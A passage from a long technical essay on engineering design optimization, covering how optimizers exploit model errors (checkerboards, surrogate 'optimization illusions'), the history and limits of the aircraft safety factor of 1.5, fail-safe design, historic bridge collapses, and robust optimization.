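|---|---|---|
| Fixed Mach numbers | 46% | 81% |
| Randomly shifted Mach numbers | 50% | 83% |
| Similar reduction at every step | 1% | 70% |

The airfoil designed for fixed Mach numbers had dips in drag at the four sampled Mach numbers, as Drela's work would suggest, but it had less drag over the range than the airfoil from the new method, which had no dips. A design can be visibly tuned to its test conditions and still be better than a more even one. Randomly shifting the samples avoided the tuning and gave the largest average drag reduction. The percentages would not carry over to a real wing because the simulation left out air friction.

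Other researchers changed the optimization problem. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* describes a method that minimizes drag at one Mach number while limiting it at another. This prevented the usual increase in drag at lower speeds. A Purdue University thesis, *Comparing optimization under uncertainty and multi-point optimization for airfoil shape design*, treated the flight speed as random. The resulting airfoil was no better than the ordinary optimum at the intended condition, but had at least 32 percent less drag at others.

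Poole, Allen and Rendall (2017), in *Objective Function and Constraints for Robust Transonic Aerofoil Optimization*, give a mathematical reason why adding conditions may not be enough. Cathleen Morawetz proved that an airfoil with no shock at one speed near the speed of sound will develop one if the speed changes slightly. Poole and colleagues therefore replaced drag as the quantity to optimize with a measure of how far the aircraft can fly, its Mach number times its lift divided by its drag. They fixed the lift and let the optimizer choose the speed. When they included the extra drag that a real wing creates by producing lift, the best designs kept a shock. These designs were more robust than those from drag minimization, and the method needed no more computation than designing for one condition.

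### Checkerboards and one-node hinges

In topology optimization, the stiffness calculation can be wrong. The program calculates how far the corners of each element move, and in the simplest type of square element, the movement of the four corners determines the movement everywhere inside. Sigmund and Petersson (1998) describe a common defect of designs calculated this way, in which solid and empty elements alternate in some regions like the squares of a checkerboard.

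A real checkerboard would have no stiffness, because squares that meet only at their corners have no area of contact. In the model, however, two solid squares that meet at a corner share a node, which transmits force between them. When the whole pattern stretches evenly, the two solid squares diagonally opposite each other at each node pull on it equally hard in opposite directions. These forces balance, so the stretching stays even. Half the squares resist it fully and the other half do not resist it at all, so the calculated stiffness is exactly half that of solid material.

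The model gives the checkerboard half the stiffness of solid material in every direction. No real arrangement of half the material can be stiffer than this, and parallel strips match it only along their length, with no stiffness across it. A gray region at half density uses the same amount of material, but with Bendsøe's correction and a power of three, it has only an eighth of the stiffness of solid material. Because the correction makes the checkerboard appear four times as stiff as the gray region, the optimizer tends to fill such regions with this false pattern.

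The same shared nodes cause problems in compliant mechanisms, which are flexible devices such as the inverter and the gripper. In the model, two solid regions that share a single node can push and pull on each other while turning freely around it. This one-node hinge lets the mechanism move a lot without using force to bend material. In a real part, the two regions would be separate or joined by a neck of material that would resist bending and might break.

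### Whether filters remove the cause or the symptom

The most direct remedy for checkerboards is a more accurate calculation. If the program divides each square into several smaller elements, or uses elements with additional nodes, the material near the corners can deform more realistically, which reduces the false stiffness that causes checkerboards. Long, Loveday and Groenwold studied how the choice of element and the method of adding up stiffness within it affect the stiffness of a checkerboard. Better elements take more computing time, and they may leave enough false stiffness that a strong penalty on gray material still makes the checkerboard score better.

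A common alternative is a filter, which replaces the density of each element with a weighted average of the densities within a certain radius. If the radius is 1.5 element widths and the weights fall steadily to zero at that distance, a perfect checkerboard becomes an almost uniform gray, with densities of 48 and 52 percent. Its calculated stiffness drops from half that of solid material to about an eighth, so creating a checkerboard no longer improves the optimizer's result. The filter doesn't correct the elements themselves, which would still overestimate the stiffness of a checkerboard if one appeared.

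Sigmund and Petersson also discuss mesh-dependence, in which different meshes lead to qualitatively different designs. The filter comes closer to removing the cause of this problem. With smaller elements, the optimizer can replace one thick bar with several thin ones, which often makes the structure slightly stiffer for the same amount of material, and it can keep doing this as the elements get smaller. The stiffness calculation may be accurate, but the designer has not specified how thin a bar may be. A filter with a radius fixed in millimeters roughly supplies that limit, so a finer mesh shows much the same layout in more detail.

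Hinges are harder to remove because a filter can turn a one-node hinge into a narrow gray neck that still bends easily. To enforce a minimum thickness, the designer can require the mechanism to work even if every edge loses a little material. A one-node hinge disappears in this thinner version, so the optimizer has to use a thicker connection. A shared node still acts as a perfect hinge in the model, but the design no longer depends on one. A thicker connection usually reduces movement, as it did in the gripper by Wang, Aage and Sigmund.

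### Limiting how far the optimizer can move

Filters work because engineers already know which patterns to distrust. When nobody knows where a fast, approximate model fails, the program can check it against an accurate one during the search. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1997) explain how to decide when to check in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*. The trust region is the set of designs close enough to the current one for the program to rely on the approximate model.

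Let f be the accurate objective and a the cheap approximation. At the current design x, the two must have the same value and the same slopes. The program finds the step s that most improves a without leaving the trust region, then calculates f at the new design. It compares the actual improvement with the predicted one:

r = (f(x) − f(x + s)) / (f(x) − a(x + s))

The program moves to the new design if f has improved and otherwise keeps the current one. It typically shrinks the trust region if r is below 0.10, enlarges it if r is above 0.75, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

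In the insulation problem from earlier, the yearly cost was 4t + 100/t dollars for a thickness of t centimeters. At 2 centimeters the cost is 58 dollars and the slope is −21, so a straight-line approximation predicts that each extra centimeter will save 21 dollars. If the trust region allows a change of 8 centimeters, the program moves to 10 centimeters and predicts an absurd cost of −110 dollars. The actual cost is 50 dollars, so r is only about 0.05. The program keeps the new thickness, since 50 is less than 58, but shrinks the trust region to, say, 4 centimeters.

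At 10 centimeters the slope is 3, so a new straight line predicts a cost of 38 dollars at 6 centimeters. The actual cost is 40.67 dollars, which is close to the minimum of 40 dollars and gives an r of 0.78. A straight line would have been useless for finding the optimum in one step, but it worked well when checked frequently.

Alexandrov and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this procedure approaches a local optimum of the accurate objective, or at least a point where its slopes are zero. Their proof covers problems without constraints, and it does not show that the accurate model matches physical behavior. If that model is a finite element calculation that overestimates the stiffness of checkerboard patterns, a trust region method can still produce a checkerboard.

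### Learned surrogates in recent engineering design

Many engineers now replace slow simulations with a surrogate, a statistical model trained on the results of earlier simulations. It can predict a new design's performance in a fraction of a second, so an optimizer can try thousands. Developers usually test a surrogate on designs held back from training, but accuracy on those designs does not guarantee accuracy at the optimum.

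An optimizer that minimizes predicted stress tends to pick designs whose stress the surrogate model underestimates. Suppose 100 designs have the same true stress, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percent. The optimizer will choose the design with the lowest prediction, which will be about 25 percent too low on average.

Another reason is that optimization drives designs toward the limits of the permitted range, where training examples are often scarce. In *HFORD*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an "optimization illusion" in the design of tiny coils for radio chips, where an optimum can meet its target according to an accurate surrogate model but miss it badly in a full electromagnetic simulation. They write that this happens when the search leaves the region covered by the training data, especially near the best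 achievable performance.

In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design of Insulated-Gate Bipolar Transistor*, Yeh (2026) measured the effect in power modules, which switch the current in electric vehicles. The variables were the type of ceramic and the thicknesses of the ceramic layer and two copper layers. Each full simulation took about three hours, so Yeh simulated 60 designs, trained surrogate models on 48 of them, and ran several optimizers on the surrogates to find modules with little warping, ceramic stress and solder strain. Yeh then ran full simulations of 13 of the resulting designs.

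The surrogate predicted warping to within about 1 percent. But for the two lowest-stress designs that the leading optimizers found, it predicted a stress 26 percent below the simulated value. None of the 13 designs had a lower stress than the best of the original 60, so the apparent improvement was an artifact of the surrogate. With one optimizer, 82 percent of the best designs had at least one thickness at or very near the end of its range.

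*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) compared optimizers, including some that use a large language model to propose new shapes, on 103 aerodynamic design tasks. For an airfoil designed for the best ratio of lift to drag at one condition, the surrogate model and a more accurate program differed by about 9 percent at the best design and by up to 18 percent elsewhere in the search. When the task was to minimize drag over several conditions, they differed by at most 2.67 percent. Errors in lift and drag can add up in a ratio, which may partly explain the larger differences in the first task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using several conditions.

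In a task to reduce the drag of a passenger car, every optimizer, including those that used a language model, found shapes with very low predicted drag and an unrealistic, drooping rear. No full simulation was available for the cars, so their true drag is unknown. The benchmark's diagnostic program recommended adding a minimum ground clearance at the rear. That constraint would exclude the suspicious shapes but would not make the surrogate more accurate.

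### What reduced the gap

In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026), Xue, Ooi and colleagues designed surfaces with a repeating metal pattern that lets some radio frequencies through and blocks others. Even when the patterns had to be symmetric, there were about 35 trillion possibilities, and the surrogate model had a dataset of only 10,000. A search that relied entirely on the surrogate found a good design less than 10 percent of the time.

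Xue and colleagues then used a physical law to judge which predictions to trust. If T is the transmitted wave and R the reflected one, both relative to the incoming wave, continuity of the electromagnetic field requires that

T = 1 + R

The surrogate predicts T and R separately, so its predictions can violate the law, and a larger violation suggests a less reliable prediction. A search that took the violation into account and checked some designs with a full solver succeeded more than half the time, using about a tenth of the computation of a search that used only the full solver. Some errors go undetected because two wrong predictions can still satisfy the law. The success rate also does not show how much the violation signal and the full-solver checks each contributed.

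Yeh reduced the gap by adding the newly simulated designs to the training data and repeating the search. The error fell from 26 percent to about 10 percent for the lowest-stress designs, and from 13–17 percent to 1–3 percent for the designs with the best overall balance. Another round hardly improved the lowest-stress predictions. Some of the remaining error may come from the simulation, since a finer mesh changed the simulated stress by up to 16 percent in either direction.

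A surrogate does not have to be accurate everywhere. *Sensitivity-Driven Adaptive Surrogate Modeling for Simulation and Optimization of Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes a method that adds accurate data only where the surrogate's errors would affect the solution. For the flight path of a hypothetical hypersonic vehicle, this worked better than adding data at random or where the surrogate was least accurate. In *Adaptive Multi-Fidelity Structural Optimization under Fluid-Structure Interaction* (2026), a search that used the accurate simulation selectively reached the same final design as one that used it throughout, even though its surrogate had relatively large errors for some designs far from the optimum.

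AI agents that run design studies can divide the work in the same way. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems* (2026) describes an agent that can explore many designs with a surrogate and switch to full simulations when accuracy is critical. The agent can therefore check the surrogate's results, but someone still has to decide when it should.

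A full simulation is also only a model. Yeh's surrogate predicted the simulated warping of the power modules almost perfectly, but the simulation itself differed from measurements of a real module by 15 to 34 percent, depending on the manufacturing stage. Yeh therefore treats the optimized modules as predictions that still need experimental confirmation or more complete data on the real module's geometry.

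## Safety factors and the record of structures in service

Engineers had to allow for errors in their calculations long before they could simulate their designs. They usually made a structure stronger than the calculation required, and aviation made this practice a rule, the safety factor of 1.5. An optimizer keeps the reserve that the rule requires, because the rule is part of the constraint, but it removes any strength beyond that.

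### How a safety factor changes the limit

Aircraft rules define the limit load as the greatest load that engineers expect a structure to meet in service, and the ultimate load as 1.5 times the limit load. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and the ultimate load without breaking.

Suppose a strut has a limit load of 100 kilonewtons (kN), and its aluminum alloy yields at 350 MPa and breaks at 450 MPa. For a cross-section of A square millimeters, the constraints are

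100,000 / A ≤ 350

150,000 / A ≤ 450

The yield limit requires a cross-section of at least 286 square millimeters, and the breaking-strength requirement raises that to 333. The lightest strut therefore has 333 square millimeters and breaks at exactly 150 kN. It has this reserve only because the regulator included it in the constraint. If the regulator raised the safety factor to 2, the lightest strut would have 444 square millimeters. A factor of 1.25 would reduce that to 286, the minimum set by the yield limit.

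The 333-square-millimeter strut has a safety factor of 1.5 and a margin of safety of zero. Engineers measure the margin of safety from the ultimate load, so zero means the strut has the required reserve and nothing more. Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure* explains that each margin applies to one load condition, one location on a part and one mode of failure. A strut with zero margin against breaking in tension may have a large margin or no margin against buckling.

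A safety factor also has no effect where another constraint is stricter. The steel rod from the earlier example breaks at about 400 MPa. With a factor of 1.5, the breaking limit requires a cross-section of 375 square millimeters, but the yield limit requires 400, so lowering the factor would not make the rod lighter.

### Where the factor of 1.5 came from

In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building a machine to hold about five times his weight. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978) traces American practice from that letter to the modern rule. In the 1920s, designers specified only the load at which each type of aircraft should break, and generally assumed that this was twice the greatest load it would meet. Flight tests undermined that assumption. In 1924 James Doolittle reached 7.8 times the force of gravity (7.8 g) in a fighter designed for 8.5 g, leaving a reserve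 of only 9 percent.

In tests reported in 1930, researchers measured tail loads on a fighter of about two-thirds of the design values. One report assumed a safety factor of 2 and concluded that the design loads should be higher. Another assumed a factor of 1.5 and treated the same measurements as support for it. The Air Corps adopted 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and for aircraft structures generally in 1934. Pilots were already flying at two-thirds of the design load without damaging their aircraft, so the new factor did not penalize existing designs.

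*The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) states that nobody could justify the 1.5 factor statistically at the time. The Air Corps chose 1.5 before it began using the aluminum alloy that some engineers believe was the source of the number. That alloy's breaking strength was about 1.5 times its yield strength, but Muller and Schmid note that the alloy in use when the Air Corps chose the factor would have given 1.7.

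Other countries chose larger safety factors without necessarily building stronger aircraft. *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* (Ebner, 1957) compared the German factor of 1.8 with the American 1.5. For very heavy aircraft, the German rules assumed a limit load of 2 g, giving an ultimate load of 3.6 g, while the American rules assumed 2.5 g, giving 3.75 g. The American rules therefore required 4 percent more strength despite their smaller factor, so comparing safety factors also requires comparing the limit loads they multiply.

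### What the reserve is for

Engineers disagree about which uncertainties the factor covers. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, list three: loads above the limit load, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the analysis assumed. They insist that the factor does not cover errors in the analysis, variation in materials or mistakes in manufacturing. The U.S. Air Force's *Factor of Uncertainty for Unmanned Air Vehicles (UAV)* (2004) gives a longer list that includes ordinary production variability and analysis errors that testing did not reveal.

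The same reserve has to cover every error and overload, whatever the engineer intended it for. The Space Shuttle rules let an analyst assume a thickness up to 10 percent above the minimum on the drawing, so a part at the minimum could have 10 percent more stress than calculated. Suppose the load is also 20 percent above the limit, and the calculation has missed another 15 percent of the stress. The actual stress is then 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.15, or about 1.52 times the calculated stress, and the part breaks. Zipay and colleagues do not count analysis errors among the reserve's purposes, which keeps it for events that careful work cannot prevent.

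Zipay and colleagues list seven airliners that broke up between 1963 and 1991 after exceeding their limit loads, most of them in storms. They also describe aircraft that survived extreme loads. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and those on board experienced up to 5 g. Ebner describes an American rule that sets the ultimate load of a large transport at 3.75 g. The force on the wings also depends on weight, so an aircraft at three-quarters of its design weight would just reach its ultimate load at 5 g. If the 747 was heavier than that, it survived a greater load than the rule required it to withstand.

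### Strength that nobody wrote down

Structures designed by hand often have undeclared surplus strength beyond what the requirements specify. A designer who needs a 2.3-millimeter sheet may use the 2.5-millimeter one in stock, which is nearly 9 percent stronger in tension. Another may leave a supporting part out of the calculation because it is difficult to include. Ebner describes German rules from the First World War that allowed for this second kind of surplus. Because the calculations left out the helpful effect of certain members, the rules required a test load 10 to 30 percent higher than the calculated one.

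Suppose that rounding adds 9 percent to a structure's strength and members left out of the calculation add 20 percent. A structure with a declared factor of 1.5 then breaks at about 1.96 times its limit load. If a detailed computer model includes the neglected members and an optimizer with free choice of thickness removes the rounding, the new structure breaks at 1.5 times its limit load. It satisfies the same rule as the old one but has little more than half the reserve above limit load.

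Zipay and colleagues advise engineers to look for unnecessary conservatism in the loads, tighten manufacturing tolerances, use optimization programs and select stronger batches of material before they consider a lower safety factor. They argue that lowering the factor saves little weight. From a study of aluminum airplanes built between 1930 and 1950, they estimate that structural weight is proportional to the factor raised to the power 0.604.

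They also give a simple way to estimate the added risk. It treats loads as normally distributed and assumes that every structure breaks at exactly its ultimate load. If the limit load is three standard deviations up the load distribution, a factor of 1.5 puts the ultimate load at 4.5 standard deviations. The method gives these results.

| Safety factor | Structural weight saved | Chance that a load exceeds the ultimate load |
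|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | 1 in 290,000 |
| 1.4 | 4% | 1 in 75,000 |
| 1.25 | 10.5% | 1 in 11,000 |

Zipay and colleagues note that the method could be seen as giving an upper bound on the risk, because it assumes that no structure is stronger than required. That assumption is pessimistic for a structure designed by hand but more realistic for an optimized one, because optimization reduces the actual strength to the required strength. The estimate leaves out structures that are weaker than the analysis predicts, so it is not an upper bound when the model contains errors.

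Engineers can lose some protection when they copy a safety factor to a new use. According to Zipay and colleagues, the factor of 1.4 common in spacecraft came from a study of the booster for the X-20, a planned military spaceplane. The study paired it with a factor of 1.1 against yielding. NASA programs later accepted 1.4 with a yield factor of only 1.0, but they added other safeguards, such as updating the flight software on launch day to control loads during ascent. An engineer who reuses the 1.4 without either the higher yield factor or the other safeguards has less protection than the X-20 study or NASA intended.

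### Why airliners are safer than their safety factor

Airliners would probably fail far more often than they do if the safety factor of 1.5 were their only protection. Acar, Kale and colleagues (2006), in *Structural Safety Measures for Airplanes*, estimate that the factor alone corresponds to a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. They put the actual rate of structural failure at about 1 in 100 million per flight segment.

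To explain the difference, the researchers built a simple probabilistic model of a representative piece of aircraft structure. Acar, Haftka and Kim's *Effects of Structural Tests on Aircraft Safety* describes a later version, which models a small region, with a width and a thickness, that fails when the stress becomes too high. Many hypothetical companies design the same aircraft, and each makes its own errors in calculating the load, predicting the failure stress and building to the intended dimensions. These errors affect every aircraft the company builds. The model then adds variability, the differences between individual aircraft in a fleet, and counts how many fail.

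Conservative material values are one source of extra safety. Designers often replace the average strength with a B-basis value, which at least 90 percent of the material should exceed, with 95 percent confidence. Suppose 50 samples of the strut's alloy have an average breaking strength of 450 MPa and a standard deviation of 36 MPa. The B-basis value is then about 391 MPa. Using it raises the strut's required cross-section from 333 to 384 square millimeters, so a strut of average strength breaks at 1.73 times the limit load.

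Manufacturers also load a complete structure in a certification test to check that it can carry what the analysis predicts. In *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, Acar, Kale and Haftka calculate that the factor of 1.5, conservative material values and certification tests together may reduce the failure probability to about 1 in 10 million. The last two measures therefore reduce it by a factor of roughly 10,000 to 100,000. They suggest that conservative load assumptions and structural redundancy may account for the remaining difference.

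The comparison with the accident record is rough. The paper on the later model calls its estimates very conservative because they assume that every aircraft experiences its limit load. If the earlier figures are based on a similar assumption, they are closer to a risk per aircraft lifetime than a risk per flight. An airliner that makes 50,000 flights with a risk of 1 in 100 million on each has a lifetime risk of about 1 in 2,000. The unexplained gap could then be much smaller than it looks, or disappear.

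Some of these protections survive optimization better than others. A B-basis value is part of the constraint, so the optimizer cannot remove it. The certification test is done on a real structure after the optimization, so it can reveal a design that depends on an error in the model. A conservative load assumption lasts only until someone revises it, and the optimizer removes redundancy unless the problem requires it.

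### Better knowledge compared with a larger factor

Acar, Kale and Haftka (2007), in *Comparing Effectiveness of Measures That Improve Aircraft Structural Safety*, used a similar model to rank the measures. Reducing variability improved safety the most, followed by reducing errors, certification testing, and an extra load factor. Acar goes further in his dissertation, *Aircraft Structural Safety*, stating that testing improves safety less than even a small reduction in errors does.

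Suppose a structure breaks on average at 1.5 times the limit load, and the combined uncertainty in load and strength has a standard deviation of 0.2 times the limit load. The average margin is then 2.5 standard deviations, so the probability of failure at the limit load is about 1 in 160. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 1.6 reduces this to about 1 in 740. Keeping the factor at 1.5 and reducing the uncertainty by a quarter reduces it to about 1 in 2,300 without adding weight.

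The 2007 study also found that certification testing works best when errors are large, while redundancy works best when they are small. Suppose a company overestimates the strength of a part by so much that every copy breaks just above the limit load. Testing one copy will reveal the error, but adding a second part of the same design may not help, because it has the same weakness. Suppose instead that the design is sound, but one part in a thousand contains bad metal. A test of one copy will almost certainly miss the problem. If two parts can each carry the load alone and their defects are independent, both will be bad in only one case in a million.

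The ranking comes from one research group's model of stress at a single point, which assumes limits on the size of the errors. It may not hold for corrosion or for fatigue, in which repeated loads make cracks grow. Acar, Kale and Haftka also found that as they added safety measures, the failure probability fell but became more uncertain. An estimate of 1 in 10 million is therefore much less reliable than one of 1 in 100.

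### Designs that survive the loss of a part

A safety factor makes a part less likely to break, while fail-safe design requires the rest of the structure to carry the load if a part does break, until someone finds the damage. Grooteman (2020), in *Probabilistic Fail-Safe structural risk analyses*, gives the example of a fighter's wing with several spars, the long beams that run from the body to the tip. The wing can often survive a broken spar, and the break may cause a large crack in the skin or a fuel leak, either of which an inspector can see.

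The number of parts matters as well as their total strength. Suppose n identical bars share a load equally and together can carry F times the limit load. If one breaks, the others can carry

F × (n − 1) / n

times the limit load. With a factor of 1.5, two bars are not fail-safe, because the remaining bar can carry only 75 percent of the limit load. Three bars are just enough if the break does not jolt the others, and four leave a reserve of 12.5 percent. One thick bar, two bars and four thin bars all contain the same amount of material, so an optimizer that minimizes weight has no reason to prefer the fail-safe version. If each joint adds weight, it will choose the single bar. To get a fail-safe design, the engineer has to require the structure to carry the limit load with any one bar missing.

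Aircraft designers adopted the fail-safe concept in the 1950s, after relying on safe life. TU Delft's *Safety Philosophies* describes safe life as replacing an aircraft before it is likely to fall below its design strength. According to *Design & certification approach* (Alderliesten, 2011), this became harder because airlines kept aircraft longer, cabin pressure increased the loads, stronger materials sometimes had poor resistance to fatigue, and more accurate calculations led to smaller margins. Fatigue had mattered less when aircraft became obsolete before they wore out.

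In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in the air after 1,286 and 903 flights. In an earlier fatigue test, cracks had appeared only after the equivalent of 16,000 flights. To save money, the manufacturer had run that test on a fuselage that had already undergone a strength test at twice the cabin pressure. The strength test demonstrated a large reserve of strength, but it also permanently stretched the most heavily stressed metal and redistributed the stress. This made the fuselage last longer than an ordinary one and hid the design's weakness against fatigue. When investigators repeated the fatigue test on an existing aircraft, the fuselage failed after 3,060 cycles.

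Fail-safe design protects against more causes of failure than a safety factor does because it does not depend on why a part breaks. A spare spar helps whether the damage comes from fatigue, corrosion, a bird strike or a manufacturing defect. Fail-safe design can still fail if many parts weaken together. Alderliesten attributes the 1988 Aloha Airlines accident to cracks at many places in a riveted joint, combined with corrosion and insufficient inspection. Grooteman notes that such widespread damage can leave the neighboring structure too weak to take over the load. A fail-safe structure therefore has a limited life, and its safety depends on how well it is inspected.

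Designers have not always chosen fail-safe design. *Revised Damage Tolerance Requirements and Determination of Fail-Safety Life Limits* (2011) recounts that the U.S. Air Force's 1974 requirements allowed either fail-safe design or slow crack growth, in which inspectors must find a crack before it becomes dangerous. In practice the focus was on slow crack growth, because most combat aircraft had many parts with no alternative path for the load.

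### Four bridges and a pattern of failure

In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), the British engineers Sibly and Walker looked for a common cause behind famous bridge collapses. They argued that each bridge came at the end of a line of successful designs. Engineers had made the type longer, lighter or more slender until a kind of failure that had been unimportant in earlier versions determined its strength. The bridges usually had the strength the accepted method required, but the method did not cover that kind of failure.

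The Dee Bridge in Chester collapsed under a train in 1847 and killed five people. Robert Stephenson had built its 98-foot spans with cast-iron girders strengthened with wrought-iron rods, a type that had worked in shorter bridges. Sibly and Walker concluded that the long girders had twisted sideways, a movement that shorter, stockier girders had resisted. The Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a gale in 1879 with a train on it, killing about 75 people. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had made no special allowance for wind pressure on its tall, light piers.

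The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed 75 workers. Its designers had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly updating their estimate of the bridge's own weight. Huge compression members, each built from several plates, buckled because the bars that joined the plates were too weak. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in 1940, four months after it opened. Its span was 2,800 feet, but the girders that stiffened its deck were only 8 feet deep.

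Although no optimization program produced these bridges, generations of designers had kept what worked and removed material that seemed unnecessary, which is a slow form of optimization. The earlier bridges had extra resistance to twisting or wind that no one had specified, and nobody knew how much of it the next design could safely lose.

### Testing the pattern

Sibly and Walker studied only four bridges and chose them because they had collapsed, so their evidence cannot establish how often refinement leads to failure. That rate depends on how many equally daring bridges engineers built in the same period. Four collapses would be half of eight bridges but only 1 percent of 400.

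Some very slender bridges survived, including two in New York. The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with a span of 3,500 feet, nearly twice the previous record, and had no stiffening truss until engineers added a lower deck in 1962. Its weight helped keep it steady in the wind. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge opened in 1939 with shallow girders similar to those at Tacoma Narrows. Its deck moved noticeably in the wind, but engineers stiffened it after the Tacoma collapse, and it remains in use. These cases suggest that refining a design exposes the structure to new kinds of failure but does not make collapse inevitable, and that engineers can sometimes correct the problem once they have seen it.

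The four collapses also had other causes. Later investigators have blamed the Dee collapse on a fatigue crack in the cast iron. The Tay Bridge had defective castings and was poorly maintained. The Quebec Bridge carried higher loads than its designers had assumed, so a larger safety factor might have saved it. Tacoma Narrows fits the pattern best, because its materials and workmanship were sound and the accepted calculations left out the motion that destroyed it.

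### Where a larger factor does not help

The Tacoma bridge had a large reserve against steady wind. Its designers had allowed for about 120 miles per hour, and it fell in a wind of about 42. Wind pressure is proportional to the square of the speed, so the steady sideways load was about an eighth of the design value. Doubling the reserve would have made the bridge stronger against that load but done little to stop the deck from twisting. A safety factor is applied to the loads that engineers consider, so it doesn't account for a kind of failure they have overlooked.

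A safety factor can be too small even for a load the designer has considered, if that load is a small difference between large forces. Suppose two cables pull a bracket in opposite directions with forces of 1,000 and 990 newtons. The engineer takes the difference of 10 newtons and applies a factor of 1.5, so the bracket is designed to hold 15. If the stronger pull increases by 1 percent, the difference becomes 20 newtons and the bracket fails. Two large amounts also nearly canceled in the linear program PILOT4, where a factor of 1.5 on the required value would have supplied only about a ninth of the reserve needed to cover errors of 0.1 percent.

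Muller and Schmid describe a related problem in aircraft, where the same safety factor protects some parts more than others. Aerodynamic forces do not always increase in proportion to the severity of a maneuver, so some parts reach their ultimate load before the maneuver is 50 percent more severe than the limit, and others reach it later.

A general factor also adds weight whether or not it is needed, because it applies equally to loads that engineers know well and loads they can barely estimate. As with Bushnell's shell designed for a doubled load, much of the added material may go to parts that were already strong enough. The added weight is limited, however, because the factor affects only parts that have to be strong. In one fighter that Muller and Schmid examined, the skins that carry most of the bending made up about 40 percent of the wing's structural weight, and changing the factor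 would have had little effect on the flaps, actuators and seals.

A large factor can also make engineers overconfident. Zipay and colleagues found that some spacecraft engineers used a factor of 2.0 as a reason to skip structural tests. They traced the habit to a few special cases, including small modifications to payloads that had already passed tests at their ultimate loads. Other engineers then applied the factor to untested structures. Zipay and colleagues reject the practice, because doubling the calculated strength does not help if engineers are wrong about how the load travels through the structure.

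Despite these weaknesses, Muller and Schmid expected aviation to keep some kind of safety factor, because it covers many contingencies that are hard to analyze separately. A single factor also needs very little data. The U.S. Air Force bulletin allows engineers to depart from the standard rules, including the factor of 1.5, if they calculate the failure probability of the whole system from substantial statistical data. Few new designs have such data before they enter service.

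## Robust and reliability-based optimization: methods, costs and limits

Robust optimization and reliability-based optimization can allow for uncertainty more selectively than a general safety factor. Robust optimization requires the constraints to hold for every case in a stated set of conditions, while reliability-based optimization limits the probability of violating them. In both, the engineer describes the uncertainty as part of the problem, and the optimizer searches for the best design that allows for it.

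Tarek and Ray (2021), in *Robust and stochastic compliance-based topology optimization with finitely many loading scenarios*, note that topology optimization papers often use "robust" more loosely, for designs that minimize a combination of average performance and its variation. The rubbery structures of Feng, Zhang and Khandelwal were robust in this sense, so they were not guaranteed to satisfy a constraint in every case.

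### One plan for every case

The drug company in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's example shows how the stricter method works. The company has $100,000 to spend. A thousand packs of its drug sell for $6,200, cost $700 to produce and need half a gram of the active agent. Material 1 costs $100 per kilogram and contains 0.01 grams of the agent, and material 2 costs $199.90 and contains 0.02 grams. If the company buys R₁ and R₂ kilograms and makes D thousand packs, it must have enough of the agent:

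0.01 R₁ + 0.02 R₂ ≥ 0.5 D

The agent for a thousand packs costs $5,000 from material 1 and $4,997.50 from material 2. The nominal plan is therefore to buy 439 kilograms of material 2 and make 17,552 packs, for a predicted profit of $8,820. This uses all of the agent and all of the budget, so both constraints are active.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, define the robust counterpart of a problem as the same problem with one change: a plan must satisfy the constraints for all data in the uncertainty set. This replaces each constraint with infinitely many, but often only the worst one matters. The agent content of material 1 can be 0.5 percent too low and that of material 2 can be 2 percent too low, so the company needs

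0.00995 R₁ + 0.0196 R₂ ≥ 0.5 D

Material 1 is now the cheaper source, at about $5,025 for a guaranteed half gram of agent, compared with $5,099 for material 2. The robust plan is to buy 878 kilograms of material 1 and make 17,467 packs, which earns $8,295 for any agent content in the set.

With high and low batches equally likely, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski put the nominal plan's average profit at $7,843, about $450 less than the robust plan guarantees. (Recalculating from their prices gives $7,854, which hardly changes the comparison.)

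The company could instead have added a margin by keeping material 2 and buying enough extra to cover a 2 percent shortage. Within the same budget, that plan guarantees only about $6,906. The robust plan does much better because it changes the material as well as the quantity.

Robust optimization can also be too demanding, because it looks for a single plan that the company must choose before it knows the data. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example with two variables that add up to 1 and must satisfy

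a x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + b x₂ ≥ 1

Suppose a and b are uncertain, but they always add up to 2 and each lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Someone who knows their values can always find a solution, because x₁ = 1 works if a is at least 1 and x₂ = 1 works otherwise. But a fixed plan must have x₁ = 0 to work when a is 0.5, and x₂ = 0 to work when b is 0.5. The variables cannot both be zero, so the robust problem has no solution. A design that someone can adjust after measuring the conditions may therefore work even when no fixed design does.

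### How much can go wrong at once

Suppose a floor must carry 100 machines that nominally weigh 100 kilograms each, and each weight may be wrong by up to 10 kilograms. The simplest uncertainty set is a box, which lets every weight take its worst value at the same time, so the floor has to carry 11,000 kilograms. If the errors are independent, however, it is extremely unlikely that all 100 machines are 10 kilograms too heavy.

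An ellipsoidal set limits the combined size of the errors. For a constraint Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b in which each coefficient aⱼ can be wrong by up to σⱼ, the two sets require

Box: Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ σⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b

Ellipsoid: Σ aⱼxⱼ + Ω √(Σ σⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b

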